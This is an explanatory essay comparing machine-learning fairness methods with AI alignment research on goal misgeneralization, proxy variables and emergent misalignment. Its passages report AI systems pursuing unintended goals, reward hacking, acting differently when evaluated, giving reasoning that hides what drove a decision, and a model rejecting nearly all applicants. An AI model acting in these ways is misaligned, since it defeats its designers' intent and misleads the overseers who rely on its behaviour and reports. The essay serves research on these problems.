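# Do methods for making machine learning fair also work for AI alignment?

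## Biased classifiers and misgeneralized goals: the background

Researchers in machine learning fairness study models that treat people differently because of characteristics that should not matter, such as race or sex. AI alignment researchers study how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The two fields have mostly different researchers and concerns, but both deal with models that do well in training by following a rule their designers did not intend. Fairness researchers have built tools for finding and correcting such models. Alignment researchers need similar tools for capable systems that may have learned the wrong goal. Whether the fairness tools would work for these systems depends on how similar the two kinds of failure are.

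### Proxies, spurious correlations and goals

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not depend. Deleting it from the data rarely achieves much, because other features, called proxy variables, can stand in for it. An address often predicts race quite accurately, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, give the example of a parole model that receives no data on ethnic origin but does receive the number of previous offences. The model inherits any racial bias in the policing that produced that number.

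A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a classifier can score perfectly by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. A proxy variable raises a different objection, which applies even when the link holds. A postcode may predict race just as well next year as it does today, but the decision should not rest on race at all.

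A misgeneralized goal is an unintended goal that produced good behaviour in training and that the system competently pursues in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an agent (a program that chooses actions) that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a simulated three-dimensional world. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn a numerical reward. The reward was positive for each correct sphere and negative for each mistake. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it too, skilfully avoiding obstacles but collecting one penalty after another, even though its observations included the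 penalties.

When the same researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it became incompetent instead of pursuing the wrong goal. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent in that state would usually score about 0 or 1, whereas an agent following the anti-expert scored well below zero, so competently pursuing the wrong goal did more harm than incompetence. The two failures also need different fixes. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would make it less clumsy, but if its goal is wrong they could make matters worse, because it would pursue that goal more ably.

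None of this requires the system to want anything. Shah and colleagues ask whether an observer can view the behaviour as solving some task other than the intended one, and whether the system could do the intended task with a little tuning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the first paper to demonstrate the phenomenon in experiments, offers a more formal test. For the path τ that a system follows in a new environment, A(τ) is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward would produce it, averaged over the rewards the agent might be pursuing, and D(τ) is the probability that a mechanism with no goal would produce it, averaged over such mechanisms. The system has a misgeneralized goal if it earns little of the intended reward and A(τ) is on average greater than D(τ). The test worked in a small grid world. For a policy that walked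 to the old location of its target, the negative logarithm of the probability (where lower means more likely) was 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the mechanism hypothesis. For a policy that had merely broken down, the figures were 72 and 69. As the researchers concede, the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, where one has to judge from behaviour.

A badly specified reward is a separate fault. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system scored highly by spinning in circles around the targets that earned points, and it never finished the race. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this fault from goal misgeneralization by how the bad behaviour scores on the training reward, which is well if the reward was badly specified and poorly if the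 goal misgeneralized.

### Medical costs and a moved coin

The best-known case of a faulty proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, using its inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Although the software did not use race as an input, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the risk score, where it selected patients automatically, had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

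The bias came from the target the software was trained to predict. The software was meant to find people who would need care, but its makers had trained it to predict what their care would cost. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they have had less access to treatment. A model that predicts cost well will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. Removing the gap in health at equal scores would have raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers kept the model and its inputs but replaced the target with an index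 that combined health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84 per cent.

The standard example of a misgeneralized goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, as skillfully as before. Moving to the coin and moving right had required the same actions throughout training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

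It is a little less certain than retellings suggest that the agents ignored the coin, because an agent heading for the end of a level will hit many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, against 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent, and the small difference may only reflect skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues found somewhat fewer misses than they had calculated for an agent that could not see the coin, so the coin may still have had a weak influence. An effect that weak hardly shows that the agent had learned to seek the coin, and the 59 per cent success rate is misleading without the baseline.

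It was also unclear which wrong goal the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how promising a situation is, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so the system had learned two different stand-ins for the coin.

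An agent can also learn a stand-in that matches the intended goal only imperfectly. In another of their games, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. After training on levels with twice as many chests as keys, it was placed in levels with twice as many keys as chests, where it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

For both the hospital software and the CoinRun agent, an easier rule (rank patients by cost, go right) mostly agreed with the intended one (rank them by need, go to the coin), and nothing in training favoured the intended rule. But the hospital software was trained on the wrong target, which it learned well, and a new label fixed it. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct, and changing the training levels helped.

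The difference also affects how the problems can be detected. Anyone who compared scores with diagnoses in the hospital's own records could have found the discrepancy. In CoinRun, the discrepancy was absent from the training runs and appeared only when somebody built a new kind of level. The hospital software's closest counterpart in alignment is therefore the boat that went in circles. The CoinRun agent is closer to the classifier that learned to detect grass, and Langosco and colleagues compare it with models that rely on unreliable features.

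### The fairness tools

Fairness research offers five main tools. A proxy-variable audit searches a model's inputs or internal workings for features that carry information about a protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about a person would be the same if their protected attribute had been different, including any effects of that difference on their other features. Paired-input tests apply a simpler version of this idea by giving a model two inputs that differ in one feature, such as the name on a patient's file, and comparing its decisions. Disparate impact testing compares outcomes between groups under a rule that does not mention the groups. It often uses the "80% rule" of US employment regulators, under which no group's acceptance rate should fall below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Dataset documentation records where training data came from, whom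 it covers and what it leaves out. Bias mitigation in training changes the data or the training objective so that the model stops relying on the protected attribute.

### Is bias an alignment problem?

If bias is misalignment, these tools should carry over to alignment without much trouble. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count an AI system as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned, and they conclude that problems of fairness and bias are "fundamentally alignment problems". Fairness techniques try to fit decisions to a complicated human aim, such as choosing between job applicants on ability but not on gender or race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts. Neither can provide for every contingency, so misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. The argument fits the hospital software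 very well, but it is less helpful for CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, also stress continuity. They describe biased algorithms as cases of "social value misalignment" and place them in a long line of technologies that lock in particular values. But they think AI adds something. One can ask at most whether a transport system's designers showed concern for the people affected, whereas one can ask whether an AI agent is itself compassionate. That question is about the agent's disposition, or what it would do across a variety of circumstances. This seems the right place to look for problems in applying fairness tools to alignment, because a fairness audit usually examines one familiar kind of decision, such as loans or diagnoses, while a goal may become apparent only in a kind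 of situation that nobody has thought to examine.

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designer wants. He cares about it chiefly because he puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20 per cent. He worries that companies will use alignment methods to make very cautious products, and that frustrated users will come to equate the whole problem with "making AI systems inoffensive". He thinks developers, customers and regulators should decide whether a model writes sexual content or gives political opinions. But he counts present systems as misaligned and wants to try out alignment methods on them, so he separates alignment from current applications less sharply than his title suggests. Stephen Casper, in *Existential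 AI safety is not separate from near term applications*, accepted the worry about a backlash but objected to any general notion that work on existential safety is separate from work on nearer problems.

The hospital software is hard to classify under Christiano's definition. It predicted cost, as its designers wanted, but it did not serve their purpose, which was to find patients in need. Much of the disagreement over whether bias "is" misalignment is about whether "what the designers wanted" means the prediction they asked for or the purpose behind it.

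The two research communities have worked largely apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They trace the split to a disagreement about alignment, which safety researchers treat as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat as a problem of justice. In a sign of exchange between the two, the machine learning conference ICLR hosted a workshop in April 2026 called *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems*, organised by Tang, Ganesh and colleagues (2026).

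### Four transfer conditions

A method that detects a classifier's reliance on race will detect a misgeneralized goal only if the conditions that make the method work still hold. Agreeing on what "alignment" means would not settle whether a given method works. Four of these conditions matter most.

An auditor has to know which feature to suspect. Discrimination law gives fairness auditors a short list of protected attributes, but there is no such list for goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. An auditor who suspected that the agent had memorised locations, which would be reasonable after CoinRun, could have moved the yellow line repeatedly without learning that the agent was following the colour.

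The auditor must also be able to vary or measure the suspect feature separately from the intended one. Changing the name on a patient's file is an easy way to do this. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, a longer game separated the two. They trained an agent to gather apples while monsters chased it. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always present and shields were nearly always worth picking up. In 200-step episodes, the agent had time to destroy the monsters, but it then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Such a test may not always be available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which proposes a training method, assumes that developers have access to "distinguishing" situations, in which the true goal and its stand-in call for different behavior. It acknowledges that the method may need other assumptions if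 every situation available before deployment is non-distinguishing.

Even when developers have found the right situation, they need a standard for correct behaviour in it. In CoinRun, the standard is whether the agent reaches the coin, and for the hospital software, a count of chronic conditions worked well enough. The standard is less clear for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that Shah and colleagues also discuss, which answered harmful questions informatively. OpenAI intended it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but those aims conflict when a user asks for help with a crime. Standards of fairness can also conflict. One requires that people with the same risk score go on to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. Another requires that, among people who behave the same way, each race receives the same predictions at the same rate. Except in special cases, no imperfect predictor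 can satisfy both.

Finally, the system has to behave the same way in testing as it does in use. The hospital software computes the same score from the same insurance claims whether a hospital or a researcher runs it, so auditors of such software have seldom had reason to consider this requirement. A system that can recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts, and this doesn't require much intelligence. Ngo and colleagues cite simulated organisms that evolved to detect when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards.

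## Proxy-variable audits: from postcodes to internal representations

A lender that deletes race from its data still gives its model postcodes, incomes, schools and perhaps hundreds of other possible proxies for race. If race helped to predict the lender's past decisions, those proxies will help too, and ordinary training does not penalise the model for using them. An auditor therefore has to find out how the model uses the remaining features.

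It is hard to say when a model is using a proxy variable. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, point out that with enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected attribute from all of them together. A ban on inputs that predict race would therefore rule out most machine learning. They instead define proxy use in terms of the steps inside the model.

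### Association and influence

Datta and colleagues treat a model as a program that an auditor can split into two parts. The first part computes an intermediate result from the inputs, such as whether the applicant lives in certain postcodes. The second part combines that result with the other inputs to reach a decision. The program makes proxy use of race if some split yields an intermediate result that is strongly associated with race and appreciably influences the decision.

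For an intermediate result X and a protected attribute Z, they measure association as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where H is uncertainty in bits. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. To measure influence, the auditor takes a random applicant, swaps in the intermediate result of another random applicant, leaves everything else alone, and counts how often the decision changes.

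Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of them Black and half White. Of these, 450 White and 50 Black applicants live in the north of the city, and the rest live in the south. Half of the applicants have high incomes, regardless of race or location. The lender approves only applicants who live in the north and have high incomes. Knowing an applicant's location leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about their race, and knowing their race leaves the same amount about their location. The uncertainty about race and location together is 1.47 bits, so the association between them is 1 − 0.94/1.47, or 0.36. Replacing an applicant's location with that of a randomly chosen applicant changes it half the time, and the change affects the decision only for the half with high incomes, so the influence of location is 0.25.

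The income check also has an influence of 0.25, but its association with race is zero. An auditor who measured only influence could not tell a legitimate criterion from a proxy for race. Measuring only association produces false alarms. If the lender keeps addresses only to post letters and approves everyone with a high income, location has no influence but still has an association of 0.36 with race.

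Comparing approval rates can also miss the use of a proxy. Datta and colleagues describe a lender that conceals its use of race by also approving residents of Black districts who have little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. Suppose that half the applicants in each district of the invented city are keen, and that the lender approves the keen ones in the north and the reluctant ones in the south. Both races have an approval rate of 50 per cent, yet location has an influence of 0.5, because every change of location reverses the decision.

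The association measure works in both directions so that it does not flag harmless uses of a postcode. For example, a bank might favour applicants from two postcodes, one mostly White and one mostly Black. An applicant's full postcode predicts race, but the bank uses only whether it is one of those two, which does not predict race.

All this requires access to the model's workings. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once, one of which is that replacing race with a perfect predictor of race should not change the verdict. Their algorithm therefore checks every sub-expression in the program's text and flags those that exceed both thresholds. It can miss many weak proxies that are influential only in combination. A person must then judge each flagged computation, since business necessity may excuse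 some, and US law does not count a voluntary trait such as hairstyle as a proxy even when it correlates closely with race. The method also needs data that record each person's race, and a model owner who supplies accurate information and does not try to evade the search.

### Legitimate explanations

A feature can exceed both thresholds and still be an acceptable reason for a difference. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) discusses admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their rate was slightly higher than men's after adjustment for department. If we accept choice of department as a fair reason for the difference, we are treating it as what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable, which the protected attribute affects in a way we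 consider non-discriminatory. The protected attribute also affects a proxy, but a proxy should not affect the decision. The data do not show which features are resolving variables and which are proxies, so the analyst has to decide.

Kilbertus and colleagues define the absence of proxy discrimination by an intervention. If R is the prediction and P the proxy, then for any two values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

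That is, setting everyone's proxy to p, with all the effects that would follow, would give the same distribution of predictions as setting it to p′. The intervention is on the proxy because it is hard even to say what changing a person's race would mean, whereas changing a name on a form is easy.

In their framework, deleting a proxy is enough only if the proxy has no causal path to any feature that remains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each extra point in a neighbourhood's rating raises the value of a home by 2 units, and that a model adds 3 points to a credit score for each unit of home value. A one-point increase in the rating then raises the score by 6 points, even if the model never receives the rating as an input. The remedy in this case is to give the model the rating with a weight of −6, which cancels the indirect effect. Race may still affect the score through other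 routes, which the definition allows.

The remedy depends on having the right causal model, and observed data may not supply one. Different causal structures can generate the same data, and Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based on the data alone can generally determine whether an influence of the protected attribute bypasses the resolving variables. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) cites a different legal definition by Prince and Schwarcz, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome because of a causal link between the protected characteristic and that outcome.

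### Concepts inside a network

A large neural network computes with activations, long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, so its code has no line that tests a postcode. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction, a pattern in these numbers that grows stronger or weaker with the concept. Auditors can therefore apply a version of the proxy audit to activations. They establish the association by finding a direction that tracks race, and measure the influence by editing the activations along that direction and checking whether decisions change.

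The edits come from concept erasure, which aims to remove a concept from a model's representations and keep the rest. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) traces it to 2016, when researchers began to identify directions associated with attributes such as gender and project them out. A later method, INLP, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the information the classifier relied on, and repeats. R-LACE trains the eraser and a linear classifier against each other. LEACE, from 2023, calculates in one step a projection that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the attribute.

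These guarantees do not extend to nonlinear classifiers, which can often still recover the concept. Simai and colleagues train a network to compress each representation into a form that is statistically independent of the concept but still lets the network rebuild the original when given the concept's value. They prove that if both conditions are met perfectly, no classifier can recover the concept from the compressed form. Training only approximates these conditions, and it requires a concept label for every example. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of all the other information worth keeping.

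### Résumés, companies and colleges

Karvonen and Marks (2025) made the most thorough use of internal directions to reduce bias, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the candidate's name to signal race and gender, and asked language models whether to offer an interview. Each prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and they averaged the results across the four warnings.

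The warnings appeared to work when the prompts were simple. Four open models (two versions of Gemma-3, Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B) had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include: the company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With the details of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered with only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. (That test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.) Across all the settings, gaps reached 12 points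 when averaged over the four warnings, and 15 for some individual warnings.

Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but removing it made little difference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), however, found that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between model generations and depended on the prompt.

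Colleges also served as proxies. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added a line listing membership of a college's alumni technology network. Models favoured candidates from historically Black Howard and Morehouse over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, mostly White institutions in the same two cities. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, so this preference alone does not prove that the models were responding to race. The edit provides better evidence, because it greatly reduced the gap using a race direction derived from entirely different data.

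An auditor who relied on the models' written reasoning would have missed this bias in all of them. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found a justification that mentioned race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the demographic signal reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but its chain of thought did not refer to that signal in any of those cases.

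Stronger instructions may not solve the problem. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models told to ignore race and gender with the same models when that information was absent. The instructions reduced most of the biases, but they made the models' answers less similar overall to the answers they gave without the information.

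### The edit

Karvonen and Marks obtained their directions from a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios, in which each applicant's race and gender were known. At every layer of the network, they averaged the activations over the inputs for each of two groups, such as Black and White applicants. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each component by its standard deviation so that naturally variable components would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u. They then calculated how far each group's average lay along u and took the midpoint, b. Whenever the model later processed a résumé, they changed each activation v to

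v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If one group averages 4 along the direction and the other −2, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves every activation to 1 along that direction and leaves it unchanged along all directions at right angles. They did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every word or fragment of text.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and typically to less than 1, across all four open models and all the realistic prompts. It could not be tried on the commercial models, whose internals are not public. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 lost 0.5, but the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. In preliminary trials, setting the position along the direction to zero instead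 of the midpoint worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

It is impressive that directions from short synthetic scenarios worked on real résumés, and on colleges as well as names. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias but transferred poorly between prompt templates. The new edit covered only race and gender, though, with two values for each. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models across 177 occupations. They found that the models with post-training favoured women and Black candidates but selected disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than otherwise identical candidates. There is no reason to expect edits for race and gender to remove a penalty for disability. They might even make it worse, since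 *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one bias can worsen others that weren't targeted.

### What would replace the labels?

An auditor who learns of the disability penalty can write scenarios about disabled and non-disabled applicants and calculate a new direction from them. To do the same for a misgeneralized goal, the auditor would need situations that separate the intended goal from the unintended one, and CoinRun's training levels contain none. Any internal signal that tracks the coin in those levels also tracks the end of the level, so the measure of association used by Datta and colleagues would be identical for both. The proof by Simai and colleagues does not apply either, because the unwanted concept is far from independent of the wanted one.

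An auditor who can build new situations can create the missing groups. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this for an agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, and afterwards the agent sometimes went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. By moving the cheese and watching the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer, that tracked its position. They then replaced the activity of those channels with their activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40 per cent of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels were therefore both associated with the cheese's position and able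 to influence the agent's choices, the two properties that a proxy audit tests for.

Mini and colleagues were less successful at removing the unintended goal. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector from the agent's activations made it much less likely to go for the cheese. They made a corner vector similarly, by comparing mazes whose top right corner was higher or lower. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent any less likely to go there. This is the closest test of a fairness-style edit on a misgeneralized goal, and the edit failed even though the researchers knew the goal and could vary it at will.

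They do not explain the failure. One possible reason is that the network had other ways of tracking the corner. It must have had other ways of tracking the cheese, because moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels did. Another possible reason is that the goal has no direction of its own, and the agent has only a collection of habits that happen to lead to the corner. The definition used by Shah and colleagues allows for this.

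With language models, a researcher can sometimes replace labelled examples with a description. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which researchers extract automatically from a plain-language description of a character trait by taking the difference in average activations between two groups of responses. It lists monitoring and prevention during training among their uses. Automatic extraction removes much of the labour, but someone still has to think of the trait.

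The best evidence on such methods comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model further trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralization, except that the training examples are themselves bad. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature for a "toxic persona" that researchers could adjust to increase or reduce the behaviour. The feature sometimes indicated misalignment before tests of the model's answers did.

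Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small group of such directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any bad training took place. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was word for word the same, the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while continually removing these directions from its activations. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. That is welcome here, but it means the edit did not separate the broad misalignment from the narrow lesson, as one would want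 if the lesson were useful. (Part of this collapse follows from the scoring, which used the same alignment scale for both.)

Removal after training was much less effective. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers eliminated about 36 per cent of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three permanent edits to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but none removed the disposition. After one edit, about 97 per cent of the structure re-formed in the part of the network's activity that the edit was meant to clear.

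Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, had somewhat more success after training. Removing a model's own misalignment direction after it had learned from bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 per cent, while removing a random direction had no such effect. But when they pushed a model away from the direction during training, misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 50 per cent, in each of three runs. Nadaf's method keeps the direction out of the activations altogether, whereas steering pushes the model to one side of it, and training may have counteracted that push. Anyone who applied such an edit to a goal they could not test for could not tell whether it had reduced or increased misalignment.

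The directions also depended on the training data. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from insecure code and from bad medical, financial and sports advice, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Directions from different kinds of data scored between 0.03 and 0.27, while those from repeated runs on the code data scored between 0.75 and 0.84. Removing a direction that came from other data did not remove the behaviour. Nadaf found much more in common between domains. Some of the disagreement may come from how similarity was measured. After Drake and Eberstadt corrected for the uneven spread of activations, the similarity between the financial and sports directions dropped from 0.57 to 0.04. If Drake and Eberstadt are right, a developer cannot rely on a direction extracted from one known failure to detect the next.

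Drake and Eberstadt also needed examples of the failure, because they found its direction by averaging over a model's misaligned answers. They had between 38 and 177 such answers for each kind of training data, and left out one run that produced too few. A misgeneralized goal that has not yet led to bad behaviour would provide no misaligned answers to average.

One could instead search without labels, by looking for whatever has changed inside a model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) did this for four models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features with short descriptions. Between 7 and 27 per cent of the features shifted at all during the further training, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift, so the search does reduce the number of features to examine. But when the researchers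 sorted by hand the features that had moved furthest in either direction, most were unrelated to alignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation or the presence of particular words. The researchers also knew that these models were misaligned, and so knew what to look for. With a model that might or might not have a bad goal, the same list would contain many false leads and perhaps nothing else.

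An auditor might also use the training history to list suspected proxies. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than 100 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects they had not seen together. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, tended to follow shape more than colour, and often reflected goals from an earlier stage of training. An auditor could use such patterns to decide which features to vary first, but they may not hold in other set-ups. For example, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line followed colour rather than shape.

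## Counterfactual fairness and the causal analysis of incentives

Kilbertus and colleagues judged a model by changing the proxy, because it is hard to say what changing a person's race would mean. Testing for counterfactual fairness means answering the harder question of what would have been decided had the person been of another race. This requires a causal model, because race may also have affected the person's schooling, income and address. Alignment researchers have since used similar causal models to work out which features of its environment an AI system must respond to, or would gain by influencing, to do well on its objective.

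### The definition

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables are observable, such as the colour of a driver's car. Others are background factors, such as the driver's temperament, which nobody records and nothing else in the model causes. Each observable variable has an equation that computes it from its causes. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and recomputes everything that depends on it.

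Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply this to a predictor Ŷ, a protected attribute A, other features X and background factors U. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute a and features x,

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. The arrow means that the analyst has set the attribute to that value. Both sides concern the same person, with the features that person actually has.

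The calculation has three steps: inferring the person's background factors from what is known about them, changing the attribute, and recomputing the other features and the prediction. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that wants to predict accidents. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. People of one race like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents.

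Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's taste for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for drivers of one race and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness, which also equals the accident rate. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. If A is changed to 0 and U stays the same, X becomes 2. An insurer that sets prices by X alone would therefore charge this driver for three units of risk, but would have charged for two if the driver had been of another race. Setting prices by X − A charges for two units either way. An ordinary linear regression given both car colour and race will learn this formula, so in this case leaving race out makes the prices unfair.

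A different driver with X = 3 and A = 0 has U = 3, and is more dangerous. The fair insurer charges these two drivers different prices, although they have the same taste in cars and their recorded data differ only in race. Tests that change one field of a real input and keep the rest fixed therefore don't check counterfactual fairness.

Usually one can infer only a range of likely values for the background factors, so the definition compares probabilities. Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They assumed that a student's unobserved knowledge, race and sex all influence the grades and exam scores. Predicting from inferred knowledge alone gave a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature and 0.894 for one that left out only race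 and sex. These figures may overstate how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fair, since the researchers believed that the first-year grades were biased. But to check whether the other two models were fair, they had to simulate students from the causal model they had assumed.

### Objections and replies

No data can fully confirm such a model. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even when these include experiments on every variable. For instance, the equation X = A + U assumes that a driver's personal leaning towards red would have been the same whatever their race, but it might have differed by an amount specific to each driver. Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that no experiment can distinguish these possibilities, although they can lead to different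 verdicts on fairness. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating any causal model as provisional and, where experts disagree, requiring approximate fairness under several rival models at once.

Race may also not be the kind of thing that one can switch. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), by Kasirzadeh and Smart, objects that an analyst must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to specify the changed person. For example, the analyst must decide whether a Black applicant, had she been White, would have had the same parents and grown up in the same street. Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. Experiments that randomise the names on job applications, for example, change perceived race. This reply works well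 when the concern is an employer's reaction to a name, but less well for a whole life history, because the analyst still has to decide which changes to include.

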